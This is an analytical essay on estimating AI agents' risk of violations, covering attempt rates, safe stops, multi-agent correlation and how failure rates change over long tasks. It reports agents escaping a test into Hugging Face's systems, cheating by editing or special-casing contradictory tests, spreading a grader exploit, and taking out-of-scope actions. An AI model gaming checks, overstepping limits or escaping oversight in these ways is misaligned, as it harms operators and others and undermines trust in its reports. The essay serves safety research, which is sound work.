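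In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Impossible or nearly impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked unsolvable. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but a tiny s has much the same effect as an s of zero.

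Safe stops reduce completions when the task is solvable. If the example agent raised g to 0.05 on solvable tasks too, its long-run risk of a violation would fall to 1.4%, but it would complete only 28% of its runs instead of 65%. The ideal agent stops often on impossible tasks and rarely on solvable ones, so it must be able to tell them apart.

A monitor that ends runs enters the formula in the same way as a safe stop. On the impossible task, adding a monitor with d = 0.02 to the original agent brings its limit back to 3.2%. But a monitor that shut down 2% of attempts at random would have the same effect, so a low violation rate doesn't prove that a monitor recognises danger. A monitor that only records what happens leaves F(K) unchanged.

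An agent can stop safely only if its stop mechanism works. Bouke describes a test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the abort command was misconfigured. The agent tried to give up seven more times. In the stochastic model, its safe-stop rate was zero, although it was clearly inclined to stop.

The budget formula holds only if the rates do not depend on the budget. An agent that knows it has one attempt left may take a risk it would not take with ninety left. An operator who estimated the rates after telling the agent one budget therefore can't simply put a different budget into the formula.

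### Attempt disposition and boundary yield

A violation requires an agent that tries something outside its limits and an environment that lets it happen. Bouke accordingly splits the violation rate into two factors:

e = a × b

Here *a* is the attempt disposition, the chance that the agent attempts an out-of-scope action, whether or not it knows the action is out of scope. The boundary yield *b* is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. Because *e* is the product of the two, halving either one halves *e*. The example agent's *e* of 0.001 could come from an *a* of 0.01 and a *b* of 0.1.

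Clear instructions can greatly change *a*. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), researchers gave three coding agents 128 requests each. Out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 tasks for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. When the researchers added a statement of what each request authorised and reran the tasks, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The reruns therefore didn't test how well the permission checks worked, because there was nothing for them to catch.

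*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) has the opposite problem. In part of an experiment with coding agents, a gate blocked every forbidden action. No violation could be completed there, so evidence about the agents could only come from blocked attempts, which were rare.

An experimenter can also fix *b* and see what happens to *a*. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) ran agents on simulated office and technical work and controlled whether a forbidden action would succeed. There were no violations when the action could not succeed. When it could, and the operator's restrictions were missing from the agent's context, 55% of runs contained a violation. In ten further kinds of task, restoring the restrictions cut the rate from 62% to zero even though the forbidden action still worked. Because *b* did not change, the restrictions must have lowered *a*.

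The product e = a × b is exact by the definition of conditional probability, but it does not cleanly separate the causal effect of the agent from that of its surroundings. If the operator closes one route, the agent may make more attempts to find another, and *b* then depends on which routes it picks.

*Permission Denied* (2026) has evidence of this from coding agents under a strict security policy. At least one action was blocked in 14.4% of trials on tasks that the policy did not affect, 51.6% on affected tasks, and 67.8% on tasks that the policy made impossible. Trials that ran into the ban on internet access averaged 10.5 refusals. Many of these may have been ordinary retries of a download, but they still count as out-of-scope attempts under Bouke's definition.

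Tools that are easier to use may also raise *a*. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a repair task with contradictory tests it was not allowed to edit and a forged message granting permission. With tools that required a carefully formatted patch, the agent considered the edit in one of seven runs and never made it. With a full shell and text editor, it considered the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two. The forbidden edit was technically possible in both settings, so the easier tools seem to have raised *a*. However, each setting had only seven runs, and the open tools also gave the agent other abilities.

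### A tool-access study that seems to measure both factors

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, aimed to distinguish attempted violations from completed ones. They let two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, make transfers in a simulated bank whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, while another recorded them and let them through. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%.

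Bouke treats the 82% and 41% as *a* and *ab* measured in the same runs, which would put the boundary yield at one half. This is probably a mistake. Each run used only one version of the bank, so the yield was zero or one by design. If the 82% comes from the blocking bank and the 41% from the permissive one, as Yu and colleagues describe, something other than the boundary must have halved the rate, because the permissive bank stopped nothing. The models may have behaved differently in the two banks. In one example, the model requests $2,000 at once in the blocking bank but splits it into two transfers in the permissive one.

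The ratio of one half could also simply reflect how the experimenters divided the runs. The experiment had 50 runs for each kind of request in each version of the bank, but Yu and colleagues give a sample of 100 for the 82%. If that sample combines both versions, and Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 of 50 runs in each, then 82 of the 100 runs contain an attempt and exactly 41 contain a completed violation.

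Bouke cites another experiment, by Ivanov, in which 23 of 25 runs contained a prohibited attempt and 3 achieved the attempt's intended effect. That suggests a yield of about 13% per run with an attempt. The yield per attempt could be lower, since an agent may try several times in one run.

### Giving agents a way to stop

The best-known evidence that a safe exit reduces violations comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). *ImpossibleBench* altered the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for instance by requiring a function to return two different results for the same input. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of 349 software-repair tasks with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised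 a test and returned the result needed to pass.

Zhong and colleagues then told the agents to submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

In Bouke's terms, these tasks have *s* = 0, and the new option plausibly raises *g*, so more runs end before the agent cheats. But an instruction about errors in the task may also make the agent less inclined to cheat, which would lower *a*. On a different set of tasks in the same study, changes to the wording alone cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The fall from 54% to 9% combines the two effects, and separating them would require knowing how many runs ended with the request for help and at which attempt.

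The study also roughly tests how the submission budget affects cheating. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. If every submission carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would lead to cheating in 98% of runs. A submission is evidently a poor unit of exposure here, probably because agents with a full set of tools can run the tests many times before submitting.

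In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested the exit separately from the rule against cheating. Eight newer models worked on nine programming problems that had faulty tests, with 360 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Tool for reporting a defect | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
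| Both | 5.3% |

The policy alone gave agents no new option but still prevented more cheating than the tool alone, so much of the benefit seems to come through *a*. Reporting a defect did not end the run. The model that reported most often ran longer when it did so, and the share of problems solved stayed about the same. The tool was therefore not a safe stop in Bouke's sense, although agents did not cheat in 98.7% of the runs in which they used it. Its effect is also hard to separate from its wording, because its instructions told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither measure.

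The prompt's wording can also determine which safe ending an agent chooses. In Zhang's experiments, Claude Fable 5.1 never edited a protected test. Under a strict prompt it referred the problem to a human in every run, while under a prompt that told it to stop at flawed tests it usually just stopped. A count of violations would not show this difference, which matters because a company would much rather hear about a broken test than find an abandoned task.

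The rates for GPT-5 should not serve as estimates for current agents. In *CheatBench* (2026), GPT-5 found fewer planted shortcuts than newer agents and used fewer of those it found. Zhang's results suggest the opposite trend, since GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no forbidden edits in 46 runs without social pressure or forged permission. But Zhang told the agents that the tests were contradictory, and the study counted only edits to the tests, so its results would not show subtler kinds of cheating.

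### Many agents at once

Suppose an operator starts a hundred agents like the one in the example and gives each of them 11 attempts. Each has a 0.94% chance of a violation. If N runs are independent, the chance that at least one contains a violation is

1 − (1 − F(K))^N

which is about 61% for a hundred agents. A single agent with all 1,100 attempts would have a risk of only 3.2%. Its run ends at the first completion or safe stop, usually within a few dozen attempts, whereas a hundred separate agents all start afresh. If they were all working on the same task and the operator stopped everyone as soon as one run ended, their combined risk would also be close to 3.2%.

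Budget caps are of little use for a group this large. To keep the combined risk under 1%, each agent's risk would have to be about 0.01%, but its first attempt alone carries a 0.1% risk. For every agent to keep its 11 attempts, e would have to fall almost a hundredfold.

Agents that run on copies of the same model, in the same environment, are unlikely to be independent. Without independence, the probability of at least one violation can lie anywhere between

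F(K) and the smaller of 1 and N × F(K)

The lower bound applies if all agents commit violations in exactly the same runs of the group, and the upper bound if no two ever do so in the same run. For the hundred agents, the bounds are 0.94% and 94%. Suppose an exposed password turns up in the shared environment on one night in ten, and violations happen only on those nights, when each agent has a 9.4% chance of one. The average risk per agent is still 0.94%, but the chance of at least one violation on a given night drops from 61% to 10%. On nights when the password is exposed, about nine agents commit violations. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies of a model in this way.

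Communication between agents is harder to model than correlation because it can change the rates themselves. A shared solution raises *s* for every agent, while a shared exploit raises *b* because attempts that the boundary would have stopped now succeed. Bouke considers treating N agents that pool their findings as a single agent with N times the budget to be only a null hypothesis against which to test real groups.

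OpenAI intended the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work separately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that there were tens of thousands of them and that roughly 1,200 found the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts that within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on every task, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Messages from other agents also affected what agents were willing to try. OpenAI describes one agent that had paused over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

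Cheating spread even faster in a Google DeepMind experiment with a hundred agents that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems past the grader in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected, and some filed complaints or warned others, but they had no way to stop it.

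Sharing can also help agents recognise that a task is impossible. In Zhang's teams of three, an agent that received a teammate's diagnosis of a contradictory test typically checked the diagnosis before acting. Teams of three different models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, while teams of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 14 of 21. Communication may therefore raise or lower the risk depending on what the agents find first.

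Bouke proposes giving groups of agents the same total number of attempts, letting only some groups share findings, and comparing their violations. The Hugging Face incident can't replace this experiment because the agents that never found the message board are a poor control group. Agents were more likely to find the board when they used a lot of reasoning effort, and most of the tasks discussed on it were ones no model had ever solved.

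## Whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task

The simplest formulas for accidents and violations assume constant rates. Accidents are too rare to test this assumption directly, but agents often fail at their tasks, and researchers have used those failures to test whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### METR's time horizon

Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals had much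 less context than someone doing similar work in their own job. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours.

Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the success rate on the vertical axis and the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. In terms of the time t itself, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

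Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may never have run for eight hours.

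The longest measured horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the second number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test has few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of them are guesses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable.

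In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described the capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with the 131 days (4.3 months) that METR (2026) estimated in January for models released since 2023.

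The horizons are less certain than this trend. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

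### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

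The exponential curve, which corresponds to a constant failure rate, fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, even though it has one parameter fewer. A constant rate would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks in a row, each with a small chance of failure, and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents fail this way and are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

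The half-life model can be checked by comparing an agent's horizons at different levels of reliability. It implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 0.8 cubed is roughly one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model also implies that the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a one-hour half-life could do, with 99% reliability, tasks that take a human 52 seconds.

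Humans did not fit the model as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate therefore predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

### Weibull curves and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the same data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which reliability engineers use for parts that wear out or break early. Its survival function is

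S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

and its hazard rate is

h(t) = (k/s) (t/s)^(k−1)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the failure rate changes over time. When k = 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. When k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

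Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model (about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading ones) and 0.37 for humans. The next table compares three agents that each complete half of their one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.7) | Human shape (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |

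If an agent completes half of its one-hour tasks and its failures follow a Weibull model with shape parameter k = 0.7, its failure rate drops by 19% each time the time spent on a task doubles. It completes more than twice as many four-hour tasks as the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts, but fails almost twice as many six-minute ones. The longest task it can complete 99% of the time falls from 52 seconds to 9.

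These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. The finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model convinced him. A better fit alone would not have, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. He also pointed out that k had hardly changed as models improved, and that the progress had come from a lower failure rate at all task lengths.

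Ord was much less sure about the ends of the curve. METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, and the data do not favour either estimate. This matters for safety because an operator who will tolerate only one failure in a hundred runs has to rely on the least certain part of the curve.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling rate

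METR's data record whether each run succeeded, but do not track the agent's progress during the task. The apparent failure rate in the third hour therefore comes from comparing two-hour tasks with different, three-hour tasks. Some tasks are harder for an agent than others of the same length.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 1 per hour. The agent's success rate on tasks of length t is then

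S(t) = ½ e^(−0.1t) + ½ e^(−t)

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.10 |

The apparent failure rate falls by more than 80%, even though the rate for each group stays constant. Both easy and hard tasks contribute to the failures among the shortest tasks. By four hours, the agent almost never succeeds on the hard tasks, so any further decline in the success rate comes almost entirely from the easy ones. The agent still fails at a rate of 1 per hour on a hard task, although someone who saw only the averages might conclude that it becomes more dependable as a task goes on.

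Statisticians call such a hidden difference frailty, after the demographers' observation that the frailest people in a population die first and leave a hardier group behind. Ord had already written in a footnote to his 2025 paper that if tasks differ in their failure rate per minute, the aggregate curve will have a thicker tail than an exponential, even if the rate is constant within every task. The footnote is a better guide to Hamilton's result than the later change of mind. Mixing people with different failure rates may also explain part of the gap between humans and agents, because Hamilton fitted one curve to all the people but a separate curve to each model.

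METR's runs are strong evidence that an agent's chance of success differs greatly between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs would have had the same outcome on only 3% of them.

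The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbs steadily outside that range. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A failure rate per human minute would look very low between 2 and 30 minutes and higher just after, even if the agent worked no differently after 30 minutes.

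### Why the curve gives only a lower bound

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly what a time-horizon curve can reveal about the failure rate within a task. In Zhao's model, each task has a frailty Z that multiplies its failure rate throughout, and all tasks have the same Weibull shape k. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

and the horizon curve is the average of p over all values of Z. The two-group example is a case of this model with k = 1 and two values of Z. The model requires the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length.

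Averaging over tasks makes the failure rate appear to fall faster, or rise more slowly, than it does within each task. If a Weibull fit to the averages has a shape of 0.6, the shape within tasks could be 0.6 if all tasks of the same length are equally hard. It could also be 1 if they differ in difficulty, or 2 if they differ more. Zhao proves that every within-task shape at or above the fitted value can produce the same curve, and that no lower shape can. The same is true of METR's logistic curve, with β as the lower bound. Collecting more tasks would give a more precise estimate of the bound but could never rule out a rising failure rate.

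In one simulation, Zhao gave each task its own constant failure rate and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape parameter was 0.53, lower than the values Ord found convincing.

The bound is more informative when β is above 1, because the shape within tasks must then be above 1 as well. β is above 1 if a model's 80% horizon is more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, and METR publishes both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its β was about 1.

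### What a second run of the same task adds

Running the same task twice makes it possible to separate the two explanations. If the task has frailty Z, and the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p squared:

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average. If S₂(t) is the share of tasks of length t on which two runs both succeed, then

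S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

In the two-group example, a single run succeeds on 34% of four-hour tasks. Two runs both succeed on 22% of them, which is also the success rate of a single run on eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is twice four, so k is 1 and the failure rate is constant, as the example assumed. This calculation doesn't require knowing which tasks were hard.

If the failure rate rises during a task, the risk of failure doubles before the task length does, so the factor is below 2 (1.4 for k = 2). If the rate falls, the factor is above 2 (2.7 for k = 0.7). Even if the rates do not follow a Weibull curve, a factor below 2 means the average failure rate did not stay level or fall throughout the task.

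This method assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a server problem spoils all the runs launched on the same afternoon, their results will agree for a reason unrelated to the task. Two runs then succeed together more often than they would if they were independent, the factor comes out too small, and a constant failure rate looks like a rising one.

A second condition, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is harder to check. The formula treats a four-hour task as the first half of an eight-hour task, so it assumes that the steps of the shorter task would be just as hard for the agent if they began a longer one. METR's data are not enough to determine whether this is true, because they don't include any task in two lengths.

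Suppose an agent completes 90% of its 24-step tasks and 50% of its 48-step tasks. It may also get through the first 24 steps of the longer tasks 90% of the time, then make most of its mistakes in the second half. Or the longer task may distract it from the start, so that it gets through the first 24 steps only 70% of the time. The completion rates are the same in both cases. Zhao proves that, as long as success falls with length, a model in which the prefix assumption holds, as in the first case, can nearly always reproduce the data on completed tasks, whatever really happened in the early steps.

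### Four experiments on the first steps

In late November 2026, Zhao tested the prefix assumption with an arithmetic task. The model starts with a number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the previous result by the next entry of one list and adds the next entry of the other. Every step has a correct answer, and a 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so Zhao could compare the first 24 answers directly.

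Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each length. Zhao fixed the designs and main analyses before seeing the results, but recorded them privately rather than in an outside registry. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The next table shows how much more often the models got the shared steps right when those steps were the whole task.

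| Experiment | Model | Steps in the two versions | Advantage of the short version, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
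| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but only 573 of 800 did when it had 48. Runs of the short version did better on 65 of the 100 problems and worse on 17. These results contradict the prefix assumption, which is that an agent's performance on the first steps of a task doesn't depend on the task's total length.

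In the replication with recommended settings, the two versions did equally well on the first six steps, and most of the extra errors appeared in steps 19 to 24. The failure rate in those steps was 1.8% if the task was about to end and 13.4% if it went on to step 48.

In the third experiment, Zhao looked for the cause. A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and also asks for more answers, so Zhao gave some runs the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists accounted for 11.5 percentage points. Asking for more answers added 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, and the sentence that limited the request seems to have had a slight effect in the other direction. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to the prompt, far less than the amounts at which researchers usually study problems with long inputs. But the output was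 also 42% longer with the longer lists, so the model may have struggled to find the right entry or may have lost track during a longer chain of reasoning.

On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more answers clearly mattered too. Some of that may come from runs that gave no usable answer, as 69 of 800 did at 96 steps. Even if all of these were counted as correct on the shared steps, the gap would still be at least 22.8 points.

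The experiments also give direct evidence that errors became more frequent within a run. If an agent's failure rate is constant or falling, its chance of getting 48 steps right is at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the Qwen experiments, the average success rate was 50 to 63 percentage points below this minimum. For gpt-oss-20b, with 96 steps, it was 13 points below. This comparison uses two points in the same run, so it does not need the prefix assumption. The failure rate therefore rose for at least some problems, though not necessarily for most.

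Long tasks were thus harder both because errors became more frequent later in the run and because early steps failed more often when they belonged to a longer task. A method that uses only completed tasks combines these two effects. When Zhao applied such a method to the replication with recommended settings, it gave a shape of 7.5, compared with 4.2 from the step-by-step record of the 48-step runs. The exact size of this gap is unreliable, but completed tasks gave the larger shape in all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B.

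Restarting partway through largely removed the problem. Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct intermediate result, and the failure rate in each block of six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%. In a real task, someone would first have to verify the intermediate result.

It is unclear how far this extends to agents, because the experiments used two small models that did arithmetic without tools and could not look at the result of an action and correct themselves. The experiments are more convincing as a counterexample, since the prefix assumption can fail badly even on a task where it looks almost trivially true. That makes it hard to assume it holds when an agent debugs a large program.

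### What METR's repeated runs suggest

METR has published the outcomes of its individual runs, so Zhao could apply the two-run method to them. The analysis covers an older set of 170 tasks and a newer set of 228, with 155 tasks in both. Two runs of the same task agreed far more often than they would if tasks of the same length were equally hard.

For GPT-5 on the newer set, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is about the same as the chance that one run of an 83-minute task succeeds. If the failure rate were constant, the second task would have to be two hours long. The corresponding shape is 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.8. The estimated shape is 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded from the same kind of data.

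The result depends on which runs and tasks are included. The next table shows how many of the leading models with enough data had an interval for k entirely above 1.

| Runs and tasks used | Older set | Newer set |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that humans had actually completed for timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
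| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

Comparing runs from different batches guards against server problems and others that affect a whole batch. The older set passes this test, and the newer one passes only partly. The last two rows, which cover all models on the newer set and not only the leading ones, are more worrying. The typical shape was about 1.3 for tasks with measured human times and almost exactly 1 for tasks with estimated times, so part of the apparent rise may come from combining two kinds of task that differ in other ways. Random errors in the human times would probably have the opposite effect and hide a rising rate.

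None of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence found an interval for the shape parameter entirely below 1. This removes most of the support for a failure rate that falls within tasks, though it does not prove that the rate never falls. Zhao also discusses an anonymous paper under review that independently reached a similar conclusion using METR's data, with corrected shape parameters above 1.

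Even if the estimates are right, a rising failure rate is only one way to read these shapes. Without the prefix assumption, a shape above 1 means task difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. A ten-hour task might be harder from the first minute because it involves a larger codebase and a more complicated goal. METR's data fit both readings equally well. A benchmark could distinguish between them by pairing short and long tasks that open the same way and recording whether each run is still on track at a fixed point.

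### From failed tasks to accidents

An operator who has only seen short runs needs to know how the failure rate changes during a run to predict the risk of long ones. If 1% of one-hour runs contain an accident, and the time to the first accident follows a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k, the risk over T hours is 1 − 0.99^(T^k).

| Shape of the accident rate | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
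|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.7 | 1% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 1% | 15% | 63% |

Hamilton's estimates would suggest the first row, and Zhao's would suggest something closer to the third. But both describe failures to complete a task, so applying them to accidents means assuming that accidents follow the same pattern over time. There is no strong reason to expect this, because a safe stop counts as a failed task and a harmful run can count as a success. The chance of an accident also depends largely on when the agent has access to something it can damage, which may be in the first or last ten minutes of the task.

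These failure rates are also measured per minute of human time, not per minute of the agent's running time. If an agent does the first half of a task in a few quick commands and spends most of the run on the second half, a rate that is constant per human minute will fall when measured per minute of running time.

The argument about mixed tasks does carry over, because it is purely mathematical. If the two groups in the earlier example were assignments with different accident rates, the accident rate in the operator's logs would fall from 0.55 to 0.12 per hour over the first four hours, because 97% of the assignments still running by then would be easy. It would be reasonable for the operator to leave an agent alone after four safe hours if its assignment were drawn at random from those still running. But this would be a serious mistake if the operator already knew the assignment was hard,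 because its accident rate would still be 1 per hour.

Until someone measures how the accident rate changes during a task, operators can reasonably start by assuming a constant rate within each kind of assignment, as long as they also calculate the risk under a rising rate before extending a time limit. Repeating the same assignment in a sandbox and recording when each violation occurs would give more direct evidence than any time horizon. Researchers have begun to do this for agents working with long contexts.

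## Why the chance of a violation can rise in a long run

Suppose the engineer in the database example had written at ten in the evening, "Show me the list before you delete anything." A few minutes later, this instruction is one of the last things the agent has read. By one in the morning, hundreds of commands and their output have followed it, and the harness may have replaced the start of the conversation with a summary. The agent, its task and its permissions are the same, but the next deletion may be much more likely to break the rule.

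A model's context is all the text it reads before choosing an action, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The context changes throughout a run, so if the chance of a violation depends on it, no schedule fixed in advance can describe the hazard rate.

### Rules from many turns ago

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 103 scenarios involving email, files, calendars, payments, network requests and scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it, and later asks it to resume the task. Shen and colleagues varied whether the second request repeated the backup rule and whether about 6,000 tokens of harmless small talk came before that request. The next table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule.

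| Second request | Without small talk | After small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the rule | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Leaves the rule out | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the increase. An agent could read the shorter request as permission to skip the backup, but GPT-5.5 broke the rule in only 1% of runs when the same request came in a short conversation. Small talk also didn't raise the violation rate when the user repeated the rule. GPT-5.5 can read up to a million tokens, so the original rule was still in its context. Four other large models had violation rates between 8.9% and 9.7% in the same condition, and the small model Qwen3.5-4B had a rate of 31.1%.

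GPT-5.5 seems to have failed repeatedly in some scenarios and rarely or never in most others. The evidence comes from a stricter failure rate that Shen and colleagues also report, which counts only failures where the matching run with a repeated rule went safely. This rate is 11.5%, and its 95% interval of 6.4% to 17.1% is almost twice as wide as 515 independent runs would give.

Over a long run, an agent's compliance with prohibitions may decline faster than its compliance with requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a simulated debugging job with eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. An operator who monitored only the incident number would have detected no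 violations. The decline is not universal, since Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule at any point in the conversation.

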